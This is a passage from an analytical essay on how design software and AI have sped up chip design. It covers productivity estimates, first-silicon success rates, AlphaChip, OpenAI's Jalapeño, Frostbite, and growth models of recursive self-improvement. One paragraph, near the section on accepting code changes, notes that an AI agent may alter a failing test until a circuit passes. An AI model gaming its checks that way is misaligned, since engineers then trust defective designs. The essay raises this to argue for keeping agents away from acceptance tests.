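| 2009 | Many identical cores | 2.0 | 1,200,000 |

Reusing blocks multiplied productivity by about 18, and using identical cores doubled it again. The 1995 entry is a change in how companies divided the work. The other four entries, for 1993, 2001, 2003 and 2005, are mainly new software, and together they multiplied productivity by about 5. On these figures, a company without those four improvements would have paid about $127 million for the 2011 chip.

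A factor of 5 may understate what software contributed. Engineers can move a block to a new chip generation more easily when software regenerates its gates and layout, so some of the gain from reuse depends on the tools. The model also starts in 1990, when engineers already had circuit simulation, automatic layout and software that generated gates from RTL code.

The individual estimates are also doubtful. In 2001 ITRS forecast that an "intelligent testbench", a tool to automate the checking of RTL code, would raise productivity by 37.5% in 2003. The 2011 edition lists the same gain for 2003 but attributes it to a different set of checking tools, with the intelligent testbench now forecast for 2012. The 60% gain for 2005 also matches the 2001 forecast. These entries look like old forecasts that nobody replaced with measurements. A Japanese industry group estimated that engineers in 1999 were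 designing 360,000 new gates a year, or twice that number when they reused earlier work. The lower figure is about six times the Gartner/Dataquest estimate.

No company would have paid $7.7 billion, or about 12,000 engineer-years, for one consumer chip. ITRS warned that without better tools, companies might have to settle for chips with "less valuable content". For example, they could have used more memory and more copies of simple circuits. Transistor counts might then have kept rising for some time, while users gained less from each new generation.

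The model is more useful for judging whether productivity kept up with the size of chips. Between the 2001 and 2011 examples, the number of gates rose 16-fold and the number designed per engineer-year rose 13-fold. The hardware design cost therefore rose by only 70%, although the two chips are different kinds of product.

According to CDRinfo, the market research firm Semico Research expected the design cost of a complex "45 nm" chip to fall by 12.7% a year as companies repeated such designs, which would halve it in about five years. At the newer "20 nm" generation, a chip priced at $20 had to sell 9.2 million units, worth more than $180 million, to break even. Companies could reuse ready-made blocks, but Semico estimated that the cost of integrating them was growing by 77% a year.

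### The share of chips that work the first time

Another measure of design tools is how often a finished design works. Harry Foster of Siemens EDA, which sells design software, has studied this through surveys the company commissions from Wilson Research Group. First-silicon success means the first manufactured version of a chip is good enough for production. Otherwise the chip company has to correct the design and manufacture it again, which takes months and often requires a new set of masks.

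Historically, around 30% of chip projects achieved first-silicon success, according to Foster's figures in Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*. His figures put the rate at 24% in the survey before 2024, with about two-thirds of projects late. Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found a rate of 14%, the lowest in two decades, with 75% of projects behind schedule. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported a rate of 5%.

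These results could have occurred even if design tools had improved, because the chips have changed too. Suppose a chip has 10 blocks, and each has an 89% chance of containing no serious error. If errors are independent, the whole chip has a 31% chance of working. Better tools then halve the error rate, raising each block's chance to 94.5%. A chip with 20 blocks now has a 32% chance of working, but one with 35 blocks has only a 14% chance, less than half that of the original chip.

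The types of company that design chips have also changed. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* finds the decline in first-silicon success especially marked among carmakers, cloud companies and consumer brands that used to buy chips and now design their own. Schedules are an even less reliable measure, because managers who expect faster tools can set earlier deadlines.

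According to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026), the surveys up to 2022 recruited people from industry lists, while those since 2024 have used a commercial provider of survey participants. The fall from 24% to 14% coincides with this change, so some of it may reflect a difference in who answered. This change does not affect the fall from 14% to 5%, but the 2024 survey had an unusually high share of unanswered questions.

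Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) argues that, before the recent decline, success rates stayed within a fairly narrow range for most of two decades because methods of checking improved about as fast as chips grew. Companies also hired more verification engineers, who check designs. SemiWiki reports from the same series of surveys that their number rose by 144% between 2014 and 2022, while the number of design engineers rose by 50%. A steady success rate can therefore hide rising effort, as can a steady doubling of transistor counts.

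### Why the contribution has no reliable measure

Wang argues that nobody can say how many times faster hardware development has become in forty years. A fair comparison would need similar products, complexity, staffing, manufacturing technology and standards for accepting a design, and all of these have changed. Public records show that particular tasks became faster or easier, but no long-run data series tracks how long a team takes to make a change and confirm that the result is acceptable.

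Available measures of productivity mostly count transistors or gates. Numetrics' *Productivity White Paper* questions whether these counts represent a design team's output, since they reflect little of how difficult a circuit was to design. Estimates of productivity growth can also vary greatly depending on what is counted. Foster (2017), in *Trends in Functional Verification*, estimates that design productivity has grown by five orders of magnitude since 1985, using the number of transistors manufactured and the number of electronic engineers. By that measure, a company that sells twice as many copies of an old chip appears to have doubled its engineers' design productivity. ITRS's estimate of 300-fold growth between 1990 and 2011 avoids this error by counting the gates in a design once, but it still counts reused gates the same as new ones.

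Surveys cannot isolate the effect of software either. Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity Keeping Pace With Complexity* reports from the 2020 survey that chips had become larger and design times shorter while team sizes stayed roughly flat. This is good evidence that output per engineer rose, but the article attributes the increase to reuse as well as better tools. To separate the two, researchers would need to compare projects of similar difficulty whose teams had different tools but the same access to reusable blocks.

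The industry needed both design software and new manufacturing equipment, and progress would have stopped if either had been missing. Crediting each with all the progress that would have been lost without it would therefore count the same progress twice. The historical record supports the claim that computers were necessary for designing later computers, but it does not show how much they raised the growth rate.

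## Tests and industrial uses of AI in chip design

Engineers can test AI by applying two methods to the same circuit and measuring both results. This comes closer to a fair comparison than the history of design software, which includes no fair comparison of the same project with and without a tool. AI has made some circuits in working chips 10% to 13% smaller. Companies also report halving design time, and one startup claims a fourfold gain in efficiency for a processor that has not been built.

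### Google's learned method of chip layout

The longest dispute over AI in chip design concerns AlphaChip, a layout method that Google researchers published in *Nature* in 2021. It handles one step of layout, placing macros, which are large ready-made blocks that mostly hold memory. Huge numbers of small standard gates go in the space between them. Badly placed macros make the wires longer and more crowded, so the chip uses more power or has to run more slowly.

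In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that places the macros on a grid one at a time. A conventional algorithm then arranges groups of standard gates around them, and the program scores the layout on estimated wire length, congestion and density. Over many attempts, the network learns from these scores to make better placements. Google pre-trained it on 20 blocks from TPUs, the company's AI chips, so that it could apply what it learned to new circuits. The paper reported that the method took less than six hours to produce layouts as good as or better than those of human experts, who needed months.

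Other researchers could not repeat this comparison because Google's TPU circuits are secret. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) instead ran Google's public code on open circuits, after rebuilding some parts that Google had not released. Simulated annealing, which Intel had used for layout in the 1980s, generally produced better placements than Google's code, and so did a commercial program from Cadence. The researchers also found that Google's code started from positions already calculated by commercial software, and that its results got worse without them.

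Markov, who had earlier written on the physical limits of computing, collected these objections in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024). Markov also objected that the *Nature* paper had not compared the method with commercial layout software. At the time, Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells such software.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the 2023 test had skipped pre-training and used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many of the processes that collect training experience. They added that the test had stopped training before the network finished learning and had used circuits from the much older 45 nm and 12 nm generations.

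The reply shows that the 2023 test did not cover the whole method. But the critics could not have pre-trained the network in the same way, because the training circuits were private. Their results are still good evidence that, without pre-training, the method has no clear advantage over simulated annealing.

*Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand, with an addendum in September 2024. Google reported then that it had used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of one TPU generation, 15 of the next and 25 of the third. On average, the wires were 3.2%, 4.5% and 6.2% shorter than in layouts by Google's engineers. The growing use suggests that those engineers find the method worthwhile, but the comparison is again with people, not with the best rival software. The gain is also modest. A wire's energy use is proportional to its length, so if wires used half of a block's energy, shortening them by 6.2%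 would save about 3% of the block's energy.

Members of the AlphaChip team have since founded Ricursive, a startup that uses AI to design custom chips. *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that investors valued it at $4 billion after an early funding round. The valuation reflects investors' expectations and is not technical evidence. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to run the pre-trained method, simulated annealing and current commercial software on the same modern circuits with equal computing time.

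### Benchmarks of chip-design agents

A benchmark gives every system the same tasks and checks, so its scores are easier to compare than companies' accounts of their own projects. Early benchmarks tested whether a model could write a short piece of RTL code whose circuit behaved like a correct version. Engineers spend much of their time on other work, and newer benchmarks cover more of it.

*Comprehensive Verilog Design Problems* (Pinckney, Deng and colleagues, 2025) introduced CVDP, a set of 783 problems in design and verification. They include writing new code, changing existing code, finding bugs and writing tests for a circuit. In mid-2025 the best models solved no more than 34% of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. AI companies have since replaced those models several times, so this score is a poor guide to current ability.

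HWE-Bench tests whether an agent can find and fix bugs in the large code repositories of hardware projects without breaking something else. CLOSER-Bench covers specification, RTL and physical layout, and gives the agent a limited budget for the whole process. A circuit can pass every logic test and still be too slow once the layout sets the lengths of its wires, in which case the agent has to go back and change the code. According to Wang, agents tested on these two kinds of benchmark still have difficulty with integration and with using feedback from tools.

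More recent scores come from OpenAI's own tests, which 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes. OpenAI used two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Models had to make the existing RTL code faster in one task and write RTL code from a specification in the other. The evaluation consisted of 9,881 scored runs with different models, tasks and budgets.

GPT-6.2 Astra used about 112,000 tokens per run and had the highest average score for improving both cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model in the same series. When it worked from a specification, its normalised scores were more than 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex.

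All five models did better when they designed a core from scratch than when they improved an existing one. But a model working from the specification had less to build, because it could leave out performance counters or some of the extra instructions, so the result does not show that starting from scratch gives better processors. The tests show rapid improvement between models, but they did not limit chip area or check timing after physical layout, so a high score does not mean that a company could sell the processor.

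Language models have also been tested on producing ideas rather than code. In *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, Sankaralingam (2026) gave them problems from published research on chip architecture, with the known solutions removed. Of 165 runs, 95% produced a workable mechanism. About a third of the runs arrived at the published solution, and nearly two-thirds arrived at a different one that also seemed valid.

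Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, argues that human teams try only 50 to 100 structurally different designs in each generation, and that AI could cut this stage from more than ten months to a few weeks. For example, chipmakers missed an opportunity when they kept selling one design for both phases of running a language model. Reading the prompt mainly requires arithmetic, while writing the answer mainly requires memory bandwidth, so chips specialised for each phase could deliver 1.8 to 2.5 times the throughput.

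Three limitations weaken the experiment as evidence. The models may have seen the published solutions during training, even though the prompts left them out. The prompts also gave them a clear statement of the problem, and Sankaralingam considers finding the right problem to be the scarce skill. Finally, a mechanism that looks workable on paper may still fail in detailed simulation, layout or manufacture.

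### Smaller circuits in real chips

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, has a language model propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best in automatic tests. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that it removed unnecessary bits from a TPU circuit for multiplying matrices. The circuit's designers confirmed that the change was correct, and Google adopted it for an upcoming TPU. AlphaEvolve showed a useful ability, but the finished chip probably gained little from the change, because the software that turns RTL code into gates had independently removed the same bits.

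OpenAI has reported larger gains from Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI models. In early 2025 the company began using its models to redesign the chip's arithmetic circuits. One change to a multiplier reduced its gate area by about 15% and let it finish in one clock cycle instead of two. A change to an adder saved a similar area without making it slower. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI estimates that such changes together reduced gate area by about 13% in the units that process lists of numbers and by about 10% in those that multiply tables of numbers. Engineers confirmed the improvements when they tested the manufactured chip.

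At most, these savings would let OpenAI fit 11% to 15% more arithmetic units into the same space. The performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by about 49% a year, so such a gain equals three to four months of progress at that rate. The real benefit is smaller because memory, wiring and control circuits also take up space, and because many AI programs spend time waiting for data.

In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it was applying the same approach to AMD's chips. Its models rewrote RTL code for important blocks of AMD's flagship GPU, which AMD's engineers had already heavily optimised. Synopsys software then checked that each block still behaved correctly and estimated its power, performance and area. Some blocks improved by up to 14% on a combined measure of the three. In AMD's next flagship CPU, the gains were below 10%.

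Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, gives the 14% figure for the GPU design, but 凤凰网 makes clear that it applies only to particular blocks. Other parts of the chip may not have improved. AMD has included some of the changes in a design that it recently sent for manufacture and plans to use others later. The project took less than five months, and OpenAI estimates that an engineering team would normally need about a year to make this much progress. If that estimate is right, AMD saved more than half a year on those blocks, in addition to getting a slightly better chip.

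### How much AI contributed to Jalapeño

Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out in nine months. 虎嗅网 puts the usual design time for a chip at 18 to 24 months, and Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut the typical timeline in half.

It is hard to say how much of the saving came from AI. In its June announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited close collaboration between its hardware and software teams, the experience of its partner Broadcom, and the use of its models in parts of the process. Tom's Hardware said at the time that it was unclear how extensively the companies had used AI. SemiAnalysis, the research firm whose public benchmark OpenAI used to test the chip, took the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but also credited heavy spending, pragmatic choices and a very good team. A company with these other advantages might have beaten the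 usual schedule without AI.

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the finished chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB200 or GB300 on three public AI models, and returned complete responses 1.7 to 3.6 times faster. These results come from working silicon, so they are stronger evidence than a simulation. The per-watt figures use each chip's rated power (700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,200 or 1,400 watts for Nvidia's chips), not the power of the whole system.

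Little of this advantage can come from the smaller arithmetic circuits. OpenAI mainly credits an architecture that keeps data close to where the chip needs it and reduces delays in communication between chips. The advantage is also not far above the historical trend. Rahman found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips grew by 40% a year, and at that rate a 1.5- to 1.9-fold gain takes between one and two years. The two Nvidia chips were already in wide use a year before OpenAI planned to start deploying Jalapeño.

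AI also helped to program the chip. Using OpenAI's coding agent, the team got three AI models that were not in the original plan running at high performance within two months. For selected parts of one model, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code written by human experts. Users can get this gain without a new round of manufacturing, but it applies only to those parts, not the whole model.

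### AI inside commercial design software

Most chip companies do not own a leading AI laboratory and will get AI through the design software they already buy. In 2020 Synopsys introduced DSO.ai, a program that uses reinforcement learning to search the many possible settings of layout software. By February 2023 its customers had used it for 100 commercial tape-outs. This is good evidence of demand, but it does not show how well the same teams would have done by choosing the settings themselves.

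Newer products give language models control over more of the process. Cadence reports up to 10 times higher productivity in selected design and checking tasks, and Synopsys reports producing checked RTL code up to 50 times faster in a demonstration. Cadence also describes an RTL checking cycle that shrank from five weeks to less than a day. Wang warns against multiplying or comparing these figures, because the companies chose different tasks, starting points and standards for accepting the result. Eliminating a five-week task that occurs once in a two-year project would shorten the schedule by less than 5%.

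According to Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, the two companies are developing a model that will operate commercial design tools itself. The partnership addresses a shortage of training data. Programmers have published enormous amounts of software, but 虎嗅网 notes that most real chip designs, and the experience behind them, remain inside chip companies.

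### Redwood and Frostbite

The most ambitious claims come from the startup Architect Labs. Its first project was Redwood, an accelerator for running AI models. According to the company's *Introducing Frostbite* (2026), its AI systems implemented, verified and deployed Redwood in "record time" from an architecture they were given. This does not establish that a Redwood chip was manufactured, because engineers can also deploy a design on a reconfigurable chip. The claim is also about the speed of development, so it does not show that Redwood is better than accelerators designed by people.

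Frostbite is a general-purpose processor from November 2026 for which AI agents also invented the architecture. In most programs, any instruction may read or change data that another instruction needs. A fast processor therefore uses a lot of circuitry to work out which instructions can run at the same time. Frostbite uses interaction nets, which represent a program as a graph. The processor computes by replacing connected pairs of nodes, and since these pairs never overlap, it can replace them in any order or all at once.

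Architect Labs illustrates this with a program that places five queens on a small chessboard so that none attacks another. The program takes 3,183 replacements, but the longest chain that must happen in order is only 262 steps, so a processor with enough units could carry out about 12 replacements at a time. Each value has a single owner and is used once, so Frostbite can keep data in small memories next to the circuits that use it, instead of in the large shared memories of an ordinary processor.

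TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) explains that people chose 25 test programs, ten of which the agents could use to tune the design. The agents then worked on the instruction set, compiler, RTL code, checks and final layout, beginning with a 141-page proposal. The company deleted this proposal after the first version of the RTL code because many of the proposal's estimates were far off.

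Architect Labs reports that its design achieves 4.59 times the performance per watt of an existing core across all 25 programs. The ratio is 3.83 on the 15 programs that the agents had not used for tuning, according to *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (Downing, 2026). If the overall figure weights every program equally, the ratio on the ten tuning programs is about six. The 3.83 ratio is the better guide to performance on new programs, and it is still large.

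Architect Labs calls the other processor a modern superscalar core, while Downing calls it an in-order core. Both can be true, since a superscalar core can start several instructions at once, and an in-order core starts them in program order. The fastest current processors also run instructions out of order when that saves time, so a fourfold lead over an in-order core does not establish a lead over them.

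For three of the programs, Architect Labs also used versions 64 times smaller than the standard benchmark because the full versions were impractical for exploring designs. Smaller programs fit more easily into Frostbite's local memories, so its lead might shrink on larger ones. Developers would also have to compile their software for a new instruction set. All the results predate manufacture. The agents completed a layout, which makes the power estimates more credible than estimates from RTL code alone, but only a manufactured chip can show whether Frostbite works at the predicted speed and power.

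### Saved design time and better chips

| Case | Design time | Quality of the chip | Evidence from silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip | Hours instead of months for one step | Wires 3% to 6% shorter in some blocks | In use in several TPUs |
| Jalapeño, arithmetic circuits | – | 10% to 13% less gate area | Confirmed in the chip |
| Jalapeño, whole chip | About half the usual time, partly because of AI | 1.5 to 1.9 times the work per watt, mostly for other reasons | Measured on working chips |
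| AMD GPU blocks | A year's progress in under five months | Up to 14% better on a combined measure | Sent for manufacture |
| Frostbite | – | 3.83 to 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple core | None yet |

In chips that have been manufactured, AI has done more to shorten design time than to improve the chips themselves. A circuit that is 10% smaller helps every user of that chip, but engineers have to find another such saving to repeat the gain. Saved time, by contrast, frees engineers for other work. According to 虎嗅网, the industry spends more than $80 billion a year on chip-design staff. If AI doubled what those people could do, the effect would resemble a very large increase in research effort.

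### Why faster code is not faster acceptance

A company can use a new circuit only after its engineers have accepted it, and Wang argues that this is the time to measure. Suppose writing the code takes 20% of the time needed for an accepted change. If a fraction f of the work becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)*

With AI that writes code 20 times faster, the result is:

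*1 / (0.8 + 0.2/20) = 1 / 0.81 ≈ 1.23*

If writing code takes 20% of design time, which is an assumption, even instant code would make design only 1.25 times as fast. The limit would be higher if AI also sped up the checking.

Wang gives an example of a change that looks finished before it is. One part of a chip sends data to another, which signals whether it is ready to receive more. The signal takes too long to arrive, so an AI assistant stores it for one clock cycle along the way. The sender now learns one cycle late that the receiver has stopped, and may send data that the receiver can't accept. A test in which the receiver never stops will not reveal the fault. Engineers need to test the circuit with many patterns of stopping and starting, and repeat the timing analysis, because the old analysis was done before the circuit changed.

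An AI system that writes its own tests may repeat its misunderstandings in them. It may also change a failing test until the circuit passes. Adding more AI checkers helps less than it seems to if they share training data or a mistaken specification. Wang therefore recommends that the agent writing the code be unable to alter the tests or requirements used to decide whether the change is acceptable.

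Generating designs faster can be counterproductive. If a company has enough computers and engineers to check 100 designs a day, an agent that produces 2,000 a day creates a backlog. The company then has to filter the designs before checking them, and a quick filter may discard an unusual design that is better than the rest.

Wang's calculations suggest that reusing earlier checks could save more time than writing code faster. Suppose a change takes 100 units of time, of which writing takes 20, checking 70 and coordination 10. Making the writing 20 times faster reduces the total to 81. If only a quarter of the checks also have to be repeated, and tracking which ones takes 4 units, the total falls to 32.5, about a third of the original. But a small edit can affect the timing of the whole chip, and if engineers have to repeat every check, the total is 85, including the tracking. No one has measured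 how often real changes allow such reuse.

### Manufacture and testing set a minimum time

The same arithmetic applies to a complete chip. Suppose a new chip takes 24 months, of which design takes 12 and manufacture, testing and preparation for sale take the other 12. If AI makes design ten times faster, the cycle becomes:

*12/10 + 12 = 13.2 months*

| Speed of design | Design | Everything else | Whole cycle | Overall speed-up |
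|---|---|---|---|---|
| As before | 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1.0 |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 1.3 |
| Ten times as fast | 1.2 months | 12 months | 13.2 months | 1.8 |
| Instant | 0 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2.0 |

Doubling the speed of design saves six months, and making it another five times faster saves less than five more months. After that, further improvement has to come from the other half of the cycle.

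Wang works out a more detailed case in which writing and specification take 15% of a project's time, checking 35%, physical layout 20%, manufacture 20%, and testing of the finished chip 10%. In the middle scenario, for about 2027 to 2031, writing becomes four times faster, checking twice as fast, and manufacture only 3% faster, and the project takes 32% less time. In the most favourable scenario, writing becomes eight times faster and checking four times faster, and the project takes half as long. The inputs are assumptions and not forecasts, but the calculation shows that a large gain in one stage produces a much smaller gain over the whole project.

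Jalapeño fits this pattern. The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that processing an advanced wafer takes about 14 to 20 weeks. Samples of Jalapeño were running in the laboratory by 24 June 2026, so if manufacture took at least 14 weeks, tape-out came no later than mid-March. In August OpenAI was still qualifying the chip for production and planned to begin deployment by the end of the year. If deployment began in December, at least nine months would have passed between tape-out and first use, the same length of time as the design stage.

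Errors can delay a chip more than slow design does. Only 5% of chip projects in the 2026 Siemens EDA survey succeeded with the first version they manufactured. Faster design saves 10.8 months in the example above, but one extra five-month round of manufacture and testing would cancel almost half of that. AI that finds one serious error before tape-out may therefore save more time than AI that writes code faster. A project could also take longer if AI lets engineers rush an unchecked design to the factory.

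A shorter design cycle does not raise the rate of progress by the same factor. Companies already develop several generations at once, so they can release a chip every year even if each one takes two years. When OpenAI published Jalapeño's results, it was already far into developing its second chip and had begun planning a third. Faster design brings in new ideas sooner, but each chip's improvement still depends partly on new manufacturing technology. According to Sankaralingam, manufacturers used to move to a new generation every 18 to 24 months and now take three to four years. Faster design lets companies release more chips within one manufacturing generation, but those chips all use the same transistors.

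### AI in manufacturing and materials research

Denser chips need new transistors, materials and equipment, and there is less evidence that AI helps develop these than that it helps design circuits. The largest measured speed-up is in calculating mask patterns. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys made some of these calculations 40 to 60 times faster, mainly by moving them from CPUs to GPUs. Existing chips are thus helping to make their successors, but the faster calculations only shorten mask preparation. They do not speed up the printing equipment or the chemical steps on the wafer.

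Gains inside factories are much smaller. Wang cites a 2026 industry analysis that associates AI with 3% to 5% higher equipment throughput in selected uses. The factory may not produce more chips if a machine other than the improved one limits production. AI could still help find the causes of defects, which would make working chips cheaper but would not shrink transistors.

Chipmakers may also be able to save some time on testing. In a study of NXP chips that each went through 41 to 164 tests, researchers proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the tests for some products. The time saved could be smaller than these percentages, because some tests take much longer than others. Dropping tests also raises the risk that faulty chips reach customers, and it removes information that engineers use to improve manufacturing.

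AI has greatly increased the number of candidate materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Deep Learning for Materials Discovery*, predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 appeared to be stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) examined the results in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found little evidence of compounds that were at once new, credible and useful. AI has improved a great deal since then, but most of the work still comes after a stable crystal has been identified. A material for transistors has to form thin, even layers, survive hundreds of other processing steps and work in billions of transistors on every chip.

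Only experiments can establish this, and the path from a first demonstration to volume production can take decades, as it did for extreme ultraviolet lithography. AI could shorten such delays by choosing better experiments and analysing failures faster. Shorter delays would probably matter more for hardware progress than another tenfold increase in the speed of writing RTL code, but no one has published a measurement of how much AI has shortened the path from a new material to a working factory process.

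## Models of computers improving the design of computers

AI tools already shorten parts of chip design, and the resulting chips can run more capable AI. The chip industry's record from 1971 to 2014 implies that the feedback loop between computers and chip design was then too weak to sustain steady growth by itself. In the simplest model, the loop would become strong enough if computers took over about a fifth of the chip research that people still do.

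### Good, Kurzweil and their critics

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design a still better one. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes this passage.

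The argument shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much. Suppose the first redesign adds 50% to a machine's performance, and each later one adds half as much as the one before. Performance then goes from 1 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and never reaches 2. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, express the possibilities in one equation:

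*dA/dt = A^(1+φ)*

Here A is the quality of the machines and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. If φ is zero, A grows exponentially. If φ is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A becomes infinite at a finite date. If φ is between −1 and 0, A rises faster and faster, but its percentage growth rate falls. If φ is below −1, A rises more and more slowly. Machines design better machines in all of these cases, so Good's premises do not establish an explosion.

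The inventor Ray Kurzweil bases a "law of accelerating returns" on the same kind of feedback. As Kurzweil (2004), in *What's Your Law?*, puts it, the more capable methods that come out of one stage of evolution help to create the next stage. Kurzweil later put the argument into equations in a book appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005). V is the computing power that a given sum buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers:

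*V = c₁W*

*dW/dt = c₂V*

*so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)*

In the model, knowledge (W) and computing power (V) grow exponentially only because the equations leave out diminishing returns. Each unit of computing adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. If knowledge increased at a rate proportional to V^0.9 instead of V, its growth rate would fall by 7% with each doubling of W. The equations also leave out the number of researchers, so they cannot account for the 18-fold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014.

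Kurzweil argues that the growth rate has itself grown exponentially. The model produces this result only if spending on computing also grows exponentially, so the model's acceleration comes from rising spending as well as from the feedback.

Jeff Hawkins objects that self-improving machines would only reach the same limit sooner. The energy efficiency of current transistors could improve about 207-fold, which would take 16 years at the recent pace. If self-improvement doubled that pace, the same gain would take eight years, but the limit would not change. doc.surf's *technological singularity* lists Hawkins and Gordon Moore among those who dispute that a singularity is plausible.

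Supporters of the feedback argument accept that there is a limit. In their 2025 note on AI-driven progress, Davidson and colleagues describe accelerating growth as one part of an S-curve, which flattens as a technology approaches its physical limits. Hawkins's reply therefore rules out endless growth but not a period of very fast growth. How much could change during that period depends on how far away the limit is.

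Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, raised a different doubt in 2018 on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. Felten used chess as an example. Players' strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating, on which a lead of 100 points gives the stronger player a 64% chance of winning. The ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, although hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially. If machine design works the same way, a machine's skill as a designer grows only with the logarithm of its intelligence, I:

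*dI/dt ∝ log I*

Intelligence after time T is then roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than linearly. Felten considers this plausible but does not claim to know that design resembles chess.

The chess example depends on the choice of unit. A 100-point Elo lead gives a 64% chance of winning, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The same problem arose over whether to count ideas as fixed amounts or as percentages. Chess ratings also do not measure how much research a given increase in computing can replace, which is what matters for chips.

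### The condition for acceleration

The growth equation for chip density, θ × S^λ × A^(−β), can include the contribution of computers. As before, β measures how fast progress gets harder and λ how much extra effort raises growth. Suppose research effort, S, combines the number of people, L, with the computing power they use, which rises in line with the level of the technology, A:

*S = L^(1−s) × A^s*

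The exponent s is the share of research effort that comes from computing. If s is 0.1, doubling the computing power raises effort by 7%, while doubling the number of people raises it by 87%. Substituting this into the growth equation gives:

*growth rate = θ × L^(λ(1−s)) × A^(λs−β)*

With a constant number of people, only the last term changes. Each improvement in A raises research effort through the exponent λs and makes further progress harder through the exponent β. There are three possible results:

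- If s is less than β/λ, the growth rate falls as the technology improves.
- If s equals β/λ, growth stays exponential.
- If s is greater than β/λ, growth accelerates.

The ratio β/λ is the inverse of the returns parameter r. With r at about 5, the threshold is about 0.2. The table is based on an initial doubling time of two years, λ = 1, β = 0.2, and a constant number of researchers.

| Share of effort from computing (s) | Change in growth rate with each doubling | Doubling time after ten doublings |
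|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13% | 8 years |
| 0.1 | −7% | 4 years |
| 0.2 | None | 2 years |
| 0.3 | +7% | 1 year |
| 0.5 | +23% | 3 months |
| 1 | +74% | 3 days |

Small differences in s have large effects because they compound. When s is above the threshold, the equation gives infinite computing power within a finite time, 29 years if s is 0.3 and 3.6 years if s is 1. No real machine can reach that, so the equation must fail before then. It can show whether growth would begin to accelerate, but not how far the acceleration would go.

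*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* distinguishes "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour, from an "intelligence explosion", in which capabilities become infinite in finite time. It also notes that most technologies arguably have some feedback, so a feedback loop alone is not enough for either.

Felten's suggestion corresponds to an s that shrinks as computers improve. If research effort were proportional to the natural logarithm of A, s would equal 1/ln A, which drops below 0.2 once A passes about 150 times its base unit. Growth could then accelerate for a while and later fade, well before chips reached a physical limit.

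### What past growth implies about the loop

Between 1971 and 2014, research effort grew by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by a steady 35%. Growth stays steady only if the extra people exactly make up for whatever the loop fails to provide:

*λ(1−s) × growth of L = (β−λs) × growth of A*

Dividing both sides by λ(1−s) and by the growth of A gives:

*(β/λ − s)/(1 − s) = 6.8%/35% ≈ 0.19*

The right-hand side is positive and s is less than 1, so β/λ must have been greater than s. The loop was therefore below the threshold, whatever the true value of s. If the loop had been at the threshold, a constant number of researchers would have kept density growing at 35%, and a growing number would have made that growth accelerate.

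This result also changes the meaning of the 0.2 threshold. The measured ratio of 0.19 equals β/λ only if computers contributed nothing to past research. If they did contribute, the ratio understates how hard the underlying problems were, because computers offset some of the difficulty.

| Past value of s | Implied threshold (β/λ) | Increase in s needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
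| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

In every row, the increase is 19% of the share that people still held, so the loop reaches the threshold when computers take over about a fifth of the remaining human work. Nobody has measured how much computers contributed to past chip research, but the condition doesn't depend on that number. If density now grows by only 28% a year and research effort still grows by 6.8%, computers need to take over about a quarter of the remaining work. With the low value of r in the economic model *GATE*, about 1.8, they need to take over more than half.

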